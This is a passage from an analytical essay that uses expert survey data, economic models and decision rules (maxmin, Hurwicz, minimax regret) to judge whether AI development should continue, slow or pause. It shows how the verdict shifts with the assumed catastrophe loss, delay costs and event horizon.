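Combining this result with the extinction question gives a rough lower limit on how many researchers disagree with the base case. The median answer to the general wording was 5%, so at least 15% of researchers must see a risk of 5% or more and still not want to slow down. Any of them who accept the base case's delay cost and K must think that slowing would leave at least 60% of the risk in place.

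Other answers in the same survey suggest that safety progress may be slow. After reading a short argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for, not what they want, 57% of respondents thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who thought it was much harder. But 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. If researchers are right that the work is neglected, a year of delay with more people working on safety would achieve more than past rates of progress suggest, but adding people would bring some of that gain even without a delay.

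Recent polls find somewhat more support for restraint, but they do not show what researchers expect it to achieve. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report in Romanian, says that almost 40% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what is probably the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If it is the same poll, more than a tenth wanted to stop.

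Another reason to doubt that slowing is necessary comes from the panel's written explanations, in which some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives very roughly a 16% chance of such a warning by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A warning that comes before the most dangerous systems would make a slowdown less necessary, but on these figures there is a large chance that none comes in the next few years. Slowing might not give much extra warning either, because it could also delay the smaller disasters.

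MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts expected practical mitigations to make AI's harms less severe, but even with those mitigations they gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% likelihood of catastrophic harm. The likelihood stayed above 10% for five of them, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. These figures can't replace the base case's 20%, because many of the 24 risks, such as environmental harm and unemployment, are very different from extinction, and a developer can adopt mitigations without slowing down. They do suggest that experts would doubt that any plan could remove nearly all of the risk, which is what the 5% for pausing implies.

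Experts also worry about some risks that a badly designed pause could increase. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 23.5% put power centralisation among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, slightly more than the 21.6% who chose dangerous capabilities. The researchers interviewed about automated AI research often raised the concentration of power too, and some explained why certain countermeasures might be worse than the problem. Survey questions about the probability of catastrophe under a pause should therefore specify who would enforce the pause and whether military projects would be exempt.

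## Using the full range of outcomes from very good to very bad

The calculations so far allow only two futures, one with a catastrophe and one in which people get the whole benefit of AI. Many researchers expect something in between. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked every participant to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Participants then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Given this assumption, a low probability for an outcome can't simply reflect doubt that AI will get that far.

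### Losses for five outcomes

The losses from the five outcomes are assumptions, like K. In units of AI's whole benefit, they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 10, from best to worst. A neutral outcome means losing the whole benefit, and an "on balance bad" outcome leaves people half a unit worse off than a neutral one.

Slowing and pausing keep their base-case delay costs and residual shares, but an averted catastrophe now becomes a neutral outcome instead of a success. If continuing would certainly lead to the worst outcome, the expected losses are

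slow: 0.2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.0

pause: 0.65 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.10

The table does the same for each outcome, next to the averages that AI Impacts reports for 2,704 answers.

| Outcome if development continues | Mean answer | Median answer | Loss: continue | Loss: slow | Loss: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.15 |
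| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.65 |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.15 |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% | 10 | 3.0 | 2.10 |
| Expected loss at the mean answer | | | 1.53 | 1.08 | 1.41 |

At the mean answer, the verdict is to slow. The medians can't serve as a probability assignment because they add up to only 75%. Their total can differ from 100% because each median can come from a different person. For example, if three people were each certain of a different outcome, the median for each of the five outcomes would be zero.

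For any single assignment, the verdict still depends only on the probability of "extremely bad", because the other four outcomes add the same amount to every act's loss. The switch points are slightly higher than in the base case, since averting a catastrophe now saves 9 instead of 10:

continue to slow: 0.2 / (0.8 × 9) = 2.8%

slow to pause: 0.45 / (0.15 × 9) = 33.3%

The medians sum to 75%. Scaling them up to 100% gives the worst outcome a probability of 6.7%, while assigning the missing 25% entirely to the worst outcome gives it 30%. The verdict is to slow AI development in both cases.

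These switch points also apply to individual answers. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. So the verdict is to slow or pause for at least 57.8% of the answers, and to pause for at most about a tenth, which leaves nearly half or more for which the verdict is to slow. Even among the 68.3% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48.4% gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

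The mean of 9% is surprisingly low. About half of the same researchers, chosen at random, also answered the general extinction question, and their mean was 16.2%. The answers here should be at least as high, since this question assumes that the technology exists and gives extinction only as an example of a very bad outcome. Perhaps people who have no idea write 50% when there are two possibilities and 20% when there are five. The median is 5% for both questions, so the difference in means comes mostly from the high answers, which would fit this explanation.

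Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question rose by half a percentage point. The verdict is to slow development at either 14% or 9%. But in a 2019 survey of AI researchers by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median for the worst outcome was 2%, which would change the verdict to continuing.

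### Each act has its own worst respondent

For continuing and slowing, the worst possible answer is still certainty of extinction or something as bad. For pausing, it is certainty of "on balance bad", which gives a loss of 2.15 instead of 2.10. Someone who gives this answer expects harm that a pause would not prevent, so the government would lose the 0.65 from delay and gain nothing. By contrast, for someone certain of extinction, a pause turns 95% of the disaster into a neutral outcome.

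The gap of 0.05 is fragile. It disappears if pausing leaves more than about 5.6% of the catastrophe risk, or turns more than a tenth of "on balance bad" futures into neutral ones. The second change is easy to imagine, because a government with more time might prevent some of the harms that worry respondents. In 2023, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. The gap stays the same, at 1.50 against 1.45, if the loss from delay is removed from both bad outcomes on the grounds that nobody loses anything by delaying a harmful technology.

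The more important change doesn't depend on that gap. Suppose a credal set contains the forecasts of a "divided" respondent, who puts 50% on each extreme, and a "gloomy" respondent, who is certain the outcome will be "on balance bad".

| Act | Loss for the divided respondent | Loss for the gloomy respondent | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 5.00 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Slow | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
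| Pause | 1.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

With the divided respondent alone, the verdict is to pause. Adding the gloomy respondent changes the verdict to slowing, even though she puts the risk of extinction at zero and p-max remains 50%. The verdict therefore no longer depends on p-max alone. The divided respondent prefers pausing and the gloomy respondent prefers continuing, but slowing is the only act that neither expects to go very badly.

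Many respondents have milder divided opinions. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. An interval for the risk of catastrophe leaves out the probability they gave to extremely good outcomes.

### A hull of whole answers

The hull now contains every mixture of the 2,704 divisions. A mixture still can't be worse for an act than the worst single answer, so an analyst can calculate every respondent's loss under each of the three acts and take the highest for each. Using a separate range for each outcome would again allow combinations that nobody gave.

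The verdict then depends mainly on the highest probability that anyone gives to "extremely bad".

- If it is 70% or more, the verdict is to pause, whatever anyone else answered. Pausing can never lose more than 2.15, while slowing would lose at least 0.2 + 2.8 × 0.7, or 2.16.
- If it is below 33.3%, slowing beats pausing for every respondent, and therefore in the worst case too.
- Between those figures, the verdict depends on the rest of the answers, including how many points the gloomiest respondents put on "on balance bad".

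Maxmin already rules out continuing. Some people put at least 25% on the worst outcome, so the worst-case loss from continuing is at least 2.5. The loss from slowing can be that large only if someone puts more than 60% on that outcome, and then the loss from continuing is over 6.

At least one respondent very likely reached 70%, though the published percentages don't prove it. About 5% of those who answered the general extinction wording did. Very high answers to the five-outcome question are not new. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that 3% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 50% in 2016, and that this group had grown noticeably by 2022. With 2,704 answers, the hull almost certainly leads to a pause. Anyone can check this by running Tom Adamczewski's open-source code, which accompanies AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in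 AI*, on the published answers.

### Trimming needs an order

Before trimming the most extreme answers, an analyst has to choose how to rank them, because each answer is a set of five probabilities with no obvious order, unlike a single percentage. AI Impacts' chart of the 2022 answers ranks respondents by the probability they gave to "extremely bad". The 2023 chart by Grace and colleagues uses a weighted sum of all five probabilities, which measures overall optimism. An analyst could also rank respondents by the expected loss that their answers imply for one of the acts.

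The choice can completely change the verdict. Suppose we start with the divided and gloomy respondents and add an optimist (99% "extremely good", 1% "extremely bad") and an average respondent, who gives the survey's mean answer. We then remove one person from each end.

| Order by | Removed | Worst loss: continue | Worst loss: slow | Worst loss: pause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "extremely bad" | Gloomy and divided | 1.53 | 1.08 | 1.41 | Slow |
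| Expected loss from continuing | Optimist and divided | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.15 | Continue |
| Expected loss from pausing | Optimist and gloomy | 5.00 | 1.60 | 1.41 | Pause |

The gloomy respondent gives the worst outcome a probability of 0%, so sorting by that outcome ranks her as the least worried of the four, while sorting by the loss from pausing ranks her as the most pessimistic. A weighted sum with equal steps between outcomes would also rank her as the most pessimistic, and would lead to a pause.

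Of these orders, the expected loss from continuing seems the easiest to defend. It measures how badly someone expects things to go if nothing changes, without using the guesses about what slowing or pausing achieves. But it depends on the assumed losses, so changing K may change who counts as extreme. The table also shows that trimming can now lead to continuing, because it may remove the people who fear extinction and keep those who expect lesser harm that slowing would not prevent.

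I chose four people to make the differences large. In the example, one order favours slowing and another favours continuing. In the real survey, those two orders probably remove many of the same people at the top, because a loss of 10 is much larger than the other losses.

When answers are ordered by the probability they give to "extremely bad", the reported spread nearly determines the verdict. Removing the top tenth leaves no answer above about 25%, which is below 33.3%, so slowing beats pausing. Slowing also beats continuing if at least one remaining answer is 20% or higher. Continuing then loses at least 2.0, while slowing loses at most 1.96 if the highest remaining answer is 20% and 2.03 if it is 25%. Both 20% and 25% are popular round numbers, so this condition almost certainly holds. Removing a tenth is therefore enough to change the verdict from pausing to slowing, whereas the general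 extinction wording probably required removing about a fifth of the answers from each end.

The bottom tenth is harder to define. Up to 36% of respondents may have given "extremely bad" a probability of exactly 0%. They would all be tied, even an optimist and someone certain of "on balance bad", so the order doesn't determine which of them to remove first.

### Weighting outcomes in a divergence ball

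A ball around the mean answer avoids the problem of ordering people. Its radius is again a limit on relative entropy. For five outcomes, relative entropy is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability in the mean answer and q is its probability in the alternative.

To find an act's worst case, consider moving a little probability from one outcome to another. The expected loss changes by the difference between the two outcomes' losses. The divergence changes by the difference between their values of ln(q/p). At the worst point in the ball, these two changes must be in the same ratio for every pair of outcomes, because otherwise some combination of moves would raise the loss without leaving the ball. So ln(q/p) must rise in a straight line with the loss, which gives

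q = p × exp(λ × loss) / Z

Z makes the five probabilities add up to 1. When λ is zero, q is the mean answer. A larger λ moves more probability to the outcomes with high losses. The analyst raises λ until the divergence equals the radius. An act's delay cost is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect the weights and the analyst can add it at the end.

For a radius of 0.1 nats, λ is about 0.125 for continuing, 0.50 for slowing and 0.84 for pausing. The table shows the worst assignment for each act.

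| Outcome | Mean answer | Worst case for continuing | Worst case for slowing | Worst case for pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| On balance good | 29% | 23.6% | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 18.2% | 20.4% | 23.2% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 16.6% | 22.5% | 30.2% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 24.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Expected loss | | 2.95 | 1.45 | 1.65 |

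The maxmin verdict is to slow AI development. For continuing, almost all of the added probability goes to "extremely bad", while for pausing most of it goes to "on balance bad" and the probability of the worst outcome rises only from 9% to 14.5%.

A ball can't give any probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the reference estimate, since multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. This doesn't matter for the mean answer, which gives every outcome at least 9%. But if a government used one adviser's answer as its reference, and that answer gave "extremely bad" zero probability, no radius would be large enough for the ball to include any chance of extinction.

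The verdict changes from slowing to pausing at a radius of about 0.42 around the mean answer. If we kept only the 9% and used the base case with two outcomes, it would change at 0.18. Counting an averted catastrophe as neutral raises that to 0.23. The rest of the increase comes from letting each act have its own worst case. As the ball grows, it includes more futures in which AI does lasting harm short of extinction, and a pause delays the benefits without preventing that harm.

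## How losses, delay costs, event definitions and decision rules move the verdict

With five outcomes, averting a catastrophe saved 9 units instead of 10, and that alone raised both switch points. The catastrophe loss, K = 10, is an assumption, as are the delay costs. This section returns to two outcomes and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the residual shares at 20% for slowing and 5% for pausing.

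### How bad a catastrophe is

In the base case, the verdict changes from continuing to slowing at a p-max of 0.2 / (0.8K), or 0.25/K, and from slowing to pausing at 0.45 / (0.15K), or 3/K. The verdict therefore depends only on p-max multiplied by K. The last three columns use AI researchers' 2023 answers to the general wording.

| K | Continue to slow | Slow to pause | Superforecasters' median (0.38%) | Median (5%) | Middle half (about 20%) | Hull (100%) |
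|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | Never | Continue | Continue | Continue | Slow |
| 10 | 2.5% | 30% | Continue | Slow | Slow | Pause |
| 100 | 0.25% | 3% | Slow | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 1,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |

When K is below 3, pausing is never best, even if catastrophe is certain. With the superforecasters' median, slowing becomes best once K passes 66, and pausing becomes best once it passes about 790. Replacing the median with the hull multiplies p-max by 20, which has the same effect on the verdict as multiplying K by 20.

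Bostrom's model counts only people alive now and implies a K of about 1.03. Views that give full weight to future generations can imply a K in the hundreds or more, but economic models of growth and extinction show why they don't have to.

### What economic models imply

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI. In his model, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year and, in some versions, halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, roughly the American figure.

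His answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, however rich people become, but there is no limit if γ is 1 or less.

Each of his cutoffs determines a value of K. Building AI has an expected loss of pK and never building it has a loss of 1, so the two losses are equal at p = 1/K. The switch points are then a quarter of the cutoff and three times the cutoff.

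| What AI brings | γ | Highest acceptable risk | K | Switch points | Verdict at 5% | Verdict at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.01 | 35% | 2.9 | 8.8%, never | Continue | Slow |
| Growth | 2 | 4.9% | 20 | 1.2%, 15% | Slow | Pause |
| Growth | 3 | 1.9% | 53 | 0.5%, 5.7% | Slow | Pause |
| Growth and half the deaths | 1.01 | 57% | 1.7 | 14%, never | Continue | Slow |
| Growth and half the deaths | 2 | 29% | 3.4 | 7.3%, 87% | Continue | Slow |
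| Growth and half the deaths | 3 | 26.5% | 3.8 | 6.6%, 80% | Continue | Slow |

If AI halves the death rate, the verdict at the researchers' median of 5% is to continue at every γ. Longer lives have this effect because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away, and they don't lose value as people get richer.

Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, far more than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect. If the death rate falls only in proportion to their life expectancy forecasts for 2100 (85 years with slow AI progress, 95 with rapid), the acceptable risk with a γ of 2 is almost exactly 10%, so K is 10, as in the base case. With a γ of 1.01, K is 2.5, and with a γ of 3, it is 14. This gives some support to the base-case K, which began as an assumption, though the panel compared slow with rapid progress and the model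 compares AI with no AI.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also prefers a γ above 1, in line with most estimates of how people behave. It finds that a planner who can't eliminate extinction risk may then prefer to do without transformative AI. It suggests that values of 1 or less partly capture a world in which a few political leaders and chief executives with little fear of extinction decide for everyone. It warns that γ describes how people spread consumption over their lives, and may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

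The effect of counting future generations depends on how long AI's benefit lasts. Suppose AI makes people immediately and limitlessly rich but doesn't change how long they live. With a γ of 2, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same ceiling, so AI only gives them a head start, while extinction loses everything that comes afterwards. Jones's formula for this case can be rewritten as

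K = 7 × (1 + 2% / D)

where D is the effective yearly discount rate, after allowing for births and deaths. At his baseline of 2%, K is 14. A K of 790 requires a rate of about 0.018%, which halves the weight on the future only every 3,900 years or so. With no discounting at all, K is infinite.

The result reverses if AI permanently lowers the death rate, because every later generation then benefits too. With less discounting, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, which makes K about 1.1. In a simpler example with constant births and no discounting, Jones finds that a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk to double everyone's lifespan, so K is 2. Someone who cares equally about all generations could therefore have almost any K.

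The result is similarly sensitive when the risk is yearly. In another of his models, society chooses how long to run AI, and should continue while the yearly risk of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life is below the growth rate. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and a γ of 1, it should run AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of 33%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start, because 2% × 6 is more than the 10% growth rate. With a yearly risk of 1% and a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years. A single choice between continuing, slowing and pausing leaves out the sensible policy of continuing for a while and then stopping. Houlden (2024), in a forum post on *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to pauses that make AI safer. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that some length of pause is optimal in certain settings.

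### What delay costs

With K at 10 and the delay costs left open, the switch points are d-slow / 8 and (d-pause − d-slow) / 1.5.

| Slow | Pause | What the costs assume | Continue to slow | Slow to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | Base case | 2.5% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | A two-year slowdown | 0.6% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | A two-year slowdown and a ten-year pause that ends on time | 0.6% | 11% |
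| 0.2 | 1 | A pause that certainly becomes permanent | 2.5% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | A pause that costs little more than slowing | Slowing drops out | Continue to pause at 2.3% |

The 0.05 and 0.22 come from Bostrom's model. Lowering only the loss from a slowdown raises the second switch point, because a pause then has to beat a better alternative. If a ten-year pause also reliably ends on time, with no risk of becoming permanent, the second switch point falls to 11%, and the verdict for the middle half of researchers' answers changes from "slow" to "pause".

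Slowing drops out when the first switch point reaches the second, which happens when

d-slow ≥ (0.8 / 0.95) × d-pause

or about 84% of the cost of a pause. K cancels out of this condition. With pausing at 0.65, slowing is never best if it costs more than 0.55. In that case the verdict goes straight from continuing to pausing at 6.8%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a delay in more detail. An AI laboratory has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and reach every stage of development no more than 12 months late. It first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

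The policy loses 13% of the value customers would get from AI over five years. When safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Replacing the 0.2 for slowing with 0.13 gives switch points of 1.6% and 35%. But the policy loses all of the value over the first two years, so the loss from a delay depends on how far ahead people look. Gan bases the scenario on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and doesn't weigh lost services against risk, so the 13% is only a rough stand-in for d.

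A value for human life gives a separate check on the ratio of d to K. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an average American's remaining life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. If a given percentage loss matters equally in every year, the 6% of output lost by starting AI-driven growth two years late adds up to 2.4 years of consumption over 40 years. Slowing makes up for this loss if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1.3 percentage points. Counting the deaths from ordinary causes in those two years, about 1.5% of humanity, as a further loss from slowing raises the required reduction to 2.8 points. The base case requires 2 points, which is between these two estimates.

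The same paper finds that even if the risk over the next decade is only 1%, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing it when half of it is removable. Counting one future generation as large as today's raises that to 29.5%, because it triples the value of survival. If counting that generation also tripled K, the base case's switch points would fall to 0.8% and 10%. Safety spending may be a substitute for delay, but none of the three acts includes it.

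K and d should come from the same view of the future. In the case where AI permanently halves the death rate and people hardly discount the future, K is only 1.1, which by itself would put the first switch point at 23%. Giving up AI forever looks terrible in that model, but a two-year delay loses only about 1.1% of AI's benefit. With both numbers changed, slowing beats continuing at any risk above about 1.3%.

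### Which catastrophe, and by when

Surveys about different disasters need different values of K. In the persuasion tournament, the median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Using the higher figures with a K of 10 would treat every disaster that kills a tenth of humanity as if it killed everyone.

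Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad, because each person faces the same chance of dying. On that view, a disaster that kills a tenth has a K of 1. Suppose the difference between the two medians is the chance of a lesser disaster of that size. The AI experts' answers are then equivalent to an extinction risk of

3% + 9% × 0.1 = 3.9%

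and the superforecasters' to about 0.56%. Changing the event and K together therefore raises the experts' figure by 30%, while changing the event alone would quadruple it. The experts' verdict is to slow in every case, and the superforecasters' is to continue.

Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse than this equivalence implies. If they are right because extinction also prevents future generations, the lesser disaster should count for even less than a tenth. But the lesser disaster might cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers, in which case it should count for much more.

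The verdicts in the expert panel's row of the master table change more easily. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median forecasts for the death of at least a tenth of humanity, if AI progress is rapid, are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With a K of 10, the verdict is to continue on the 2030 figure and to slow on the other two. If a quarter of that risk is extinction, as in the tournament experts' answers, the figures are equivalent to extinction risks of about 0.3%, 1.6% and 3.3%, and the verdict is to slow only on the 2100 figure. If none of the risk is extinction, the verdict is to continue on all three.

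The verdict also depends on the horizon when the event is extinction. In Hadshar's account of the tournament, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI experts' median is 1.1% by 2050, which leads to continuing, and 3% by 2100, which leads to slowing. A follow-up survey asked for the probability of extinction from any cause if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so adding a century changes their verdict from continuing to slowing. The experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, perhaps because they expect most of the danger to come soon after such systems arrive.

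A short horizon should apply to benefits as well as risks. Counting only catastrophes before 2030 but all of AI's benefits over the next century makes continuing look better than it is. Cutting both off at 2030 doesn't help the case for slowing either, because a two-year delay removes a large share of the benefits before that date. It is better to use a horizon long enough to include most of what is at stake, which favours 2100 over 2030.

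### Mixing the worst case with the best

Maxmin is only one way to choose with a set of probabilities. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people weigh an act's worst result against its best. If w is the weight on the worst case and p-min is the set's lowest probability, an act's score is

w(d + rK × p-max) + (1 − w)(d + rK × p-min) = d + rK[w × p-max + (1 − w) × p-min]

This is the ordinary expected loss at a weighted average of the set's lowest and highest probabilities, so the same switch points of 2.5% and 30% apply to that average.

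Equal weights on the lowest and highest probabilities give the same verdicts as maxmin. The middle half of researchers' answers (1% to 20%) counts as 10.5% and leads to slowing. The middle 90% (0% to 70%) counts as 35% and the hull as 50%, and both lead to a pause. The middle 90% leads to slowing only if w, the weight on the highest probability, is below 43%, and the hull only if w is below 30%.

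Defenders of the mix say that ignoring the best case is as arbitrary as ignoring the worst. They also say it separates how uncertain someone is, which the set can represent, from how much she dislikes uncertainty, which w represents. But someone has to choose w, and equal weights can't explain the behaviour that maxmin was meant to explain. In Ellsberg's experiment, a bet on urn B was worth between $40 and $60. With equal weights it is worth $50, the same as a bet on urn A, so no one would have a reason to prefer urn A.

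### Minimising regret

An act's regret is its loss minus the loss from the act that would have been best. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the act whose largest regret over the set is smallest.

Suppose the set runs from zero to p-max, written p in the table.

| Act | Regret if the risk is 0 | Regret at p between 2.5% and 30% | Regret at p above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
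| Continue | 0 | 8p − 0.2 | 9.5p − 0.65 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5p − 0.45 |
| Pause | 0.65 | 0.45 − 1.5p | 0 |

Regret is always largest at one end of the set. Continuing and slowing are equally good when the regret of having taken the risk equals the regret of having slowed for nothing:

8p − 0.2 = 0.2, so p = 5%

Slowing and pausing are equally good when

1.5p − 0.45 = 0.65, so p = 73.3%

Both switch points at least double, because the rule also counts the mistake of being too careful. The hull of researchers' answers still leads to a pause and the middle half to slowing, but the middle 90%, which ends at 70%, now leads to slowing instead of a pause. Raising the lower end of the set from 0% to 1% lowers the switch points to 4% and 67%.

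The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for public policy on the grounds that it considers every possible state of the world, whereas maxmin can be decided entirely by states in which all the options do badly. This objection to maxmin matters here because, when slowing might do nothing, maxmin favours continuing at any level of risk. At a risk of 20%, minimax regret favours slowing, because slowing in vain loses 0.2, while not slowing when it would have worked loses 1.4.

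The main weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the verdict. At 70%, the largest regret is 0.6 for slowing and 0.65 for pausing, so the verdict is to slow. Suppose a government rules out continuing. At a risk of zero, pausing is then compared with slowing instead of continuing, and its regret falls to 0.45. Slowing still has a regret of 0.6, so the verdict changes to a pause, even though the government has learned nothing about AI. Maxmin and Hurwicz's mix avoid this problem because they score each option on its own.

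### Which assumptions matter most

To rank the assumptions, I counted a number as defensible if a published model or forecast supports it, or if it follows directly from one. Delay costs had to fit a slowdown of one or two years or stay at the base case. A pause could end after ten years or never. A mixed decision rule had to give the worst case at least half the weight. I allowed any set of probabilities from the median alone to the hull.

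The factor is how much the change moves p-max or a switch point. "Middle half" means the middle half of the researchers' answers to the general wording, where p-max is 20%.

| Rank | Assumption | Defensible change | Factor | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophe loss K | From 1.03 (people now alive) to 111 (little discounting, γ of 3) | About 108 | Middle half: continue to pause |
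| 2 | Construction of the set | From the median (5%) to the hull (100%) | 20 | Same survey: slow to pause |
| 3 | Delay costs | From 0.05 and 0.22 to 0.2 and 1 | 4 to 5 | Middle half: pause to slow |
| 4 | Horizon | From 2050 to 2100, for AI experts' extinction forecasts | 2.7 | AI experts: continue to slow |
| 5 | Decision rule | From maxmin to minimax regret, or to equal weights | 2 to 2.4 | Middle half: none; middle 90%: pause to slow under regret |
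| 6 | Event, with K adjusted | From extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity, for AI experts | 1.3 | None |

The fourth row would rank higher for superforecasters, whose extinction forecast rises thirteenfold, from 0.03% by 2050 to 0.38% by 2100. But the verdict is to continue with either figure.

K ranks first because the table includes moral views as different as counting only the living and giving great weight to the distant future. For someone who accepts Jones's baseline discounting and the expert panel's forecasts of life expectancy, K is between 2.5 and 14, a factor of less than 6, so how the set of probabilities is constructed matters most.
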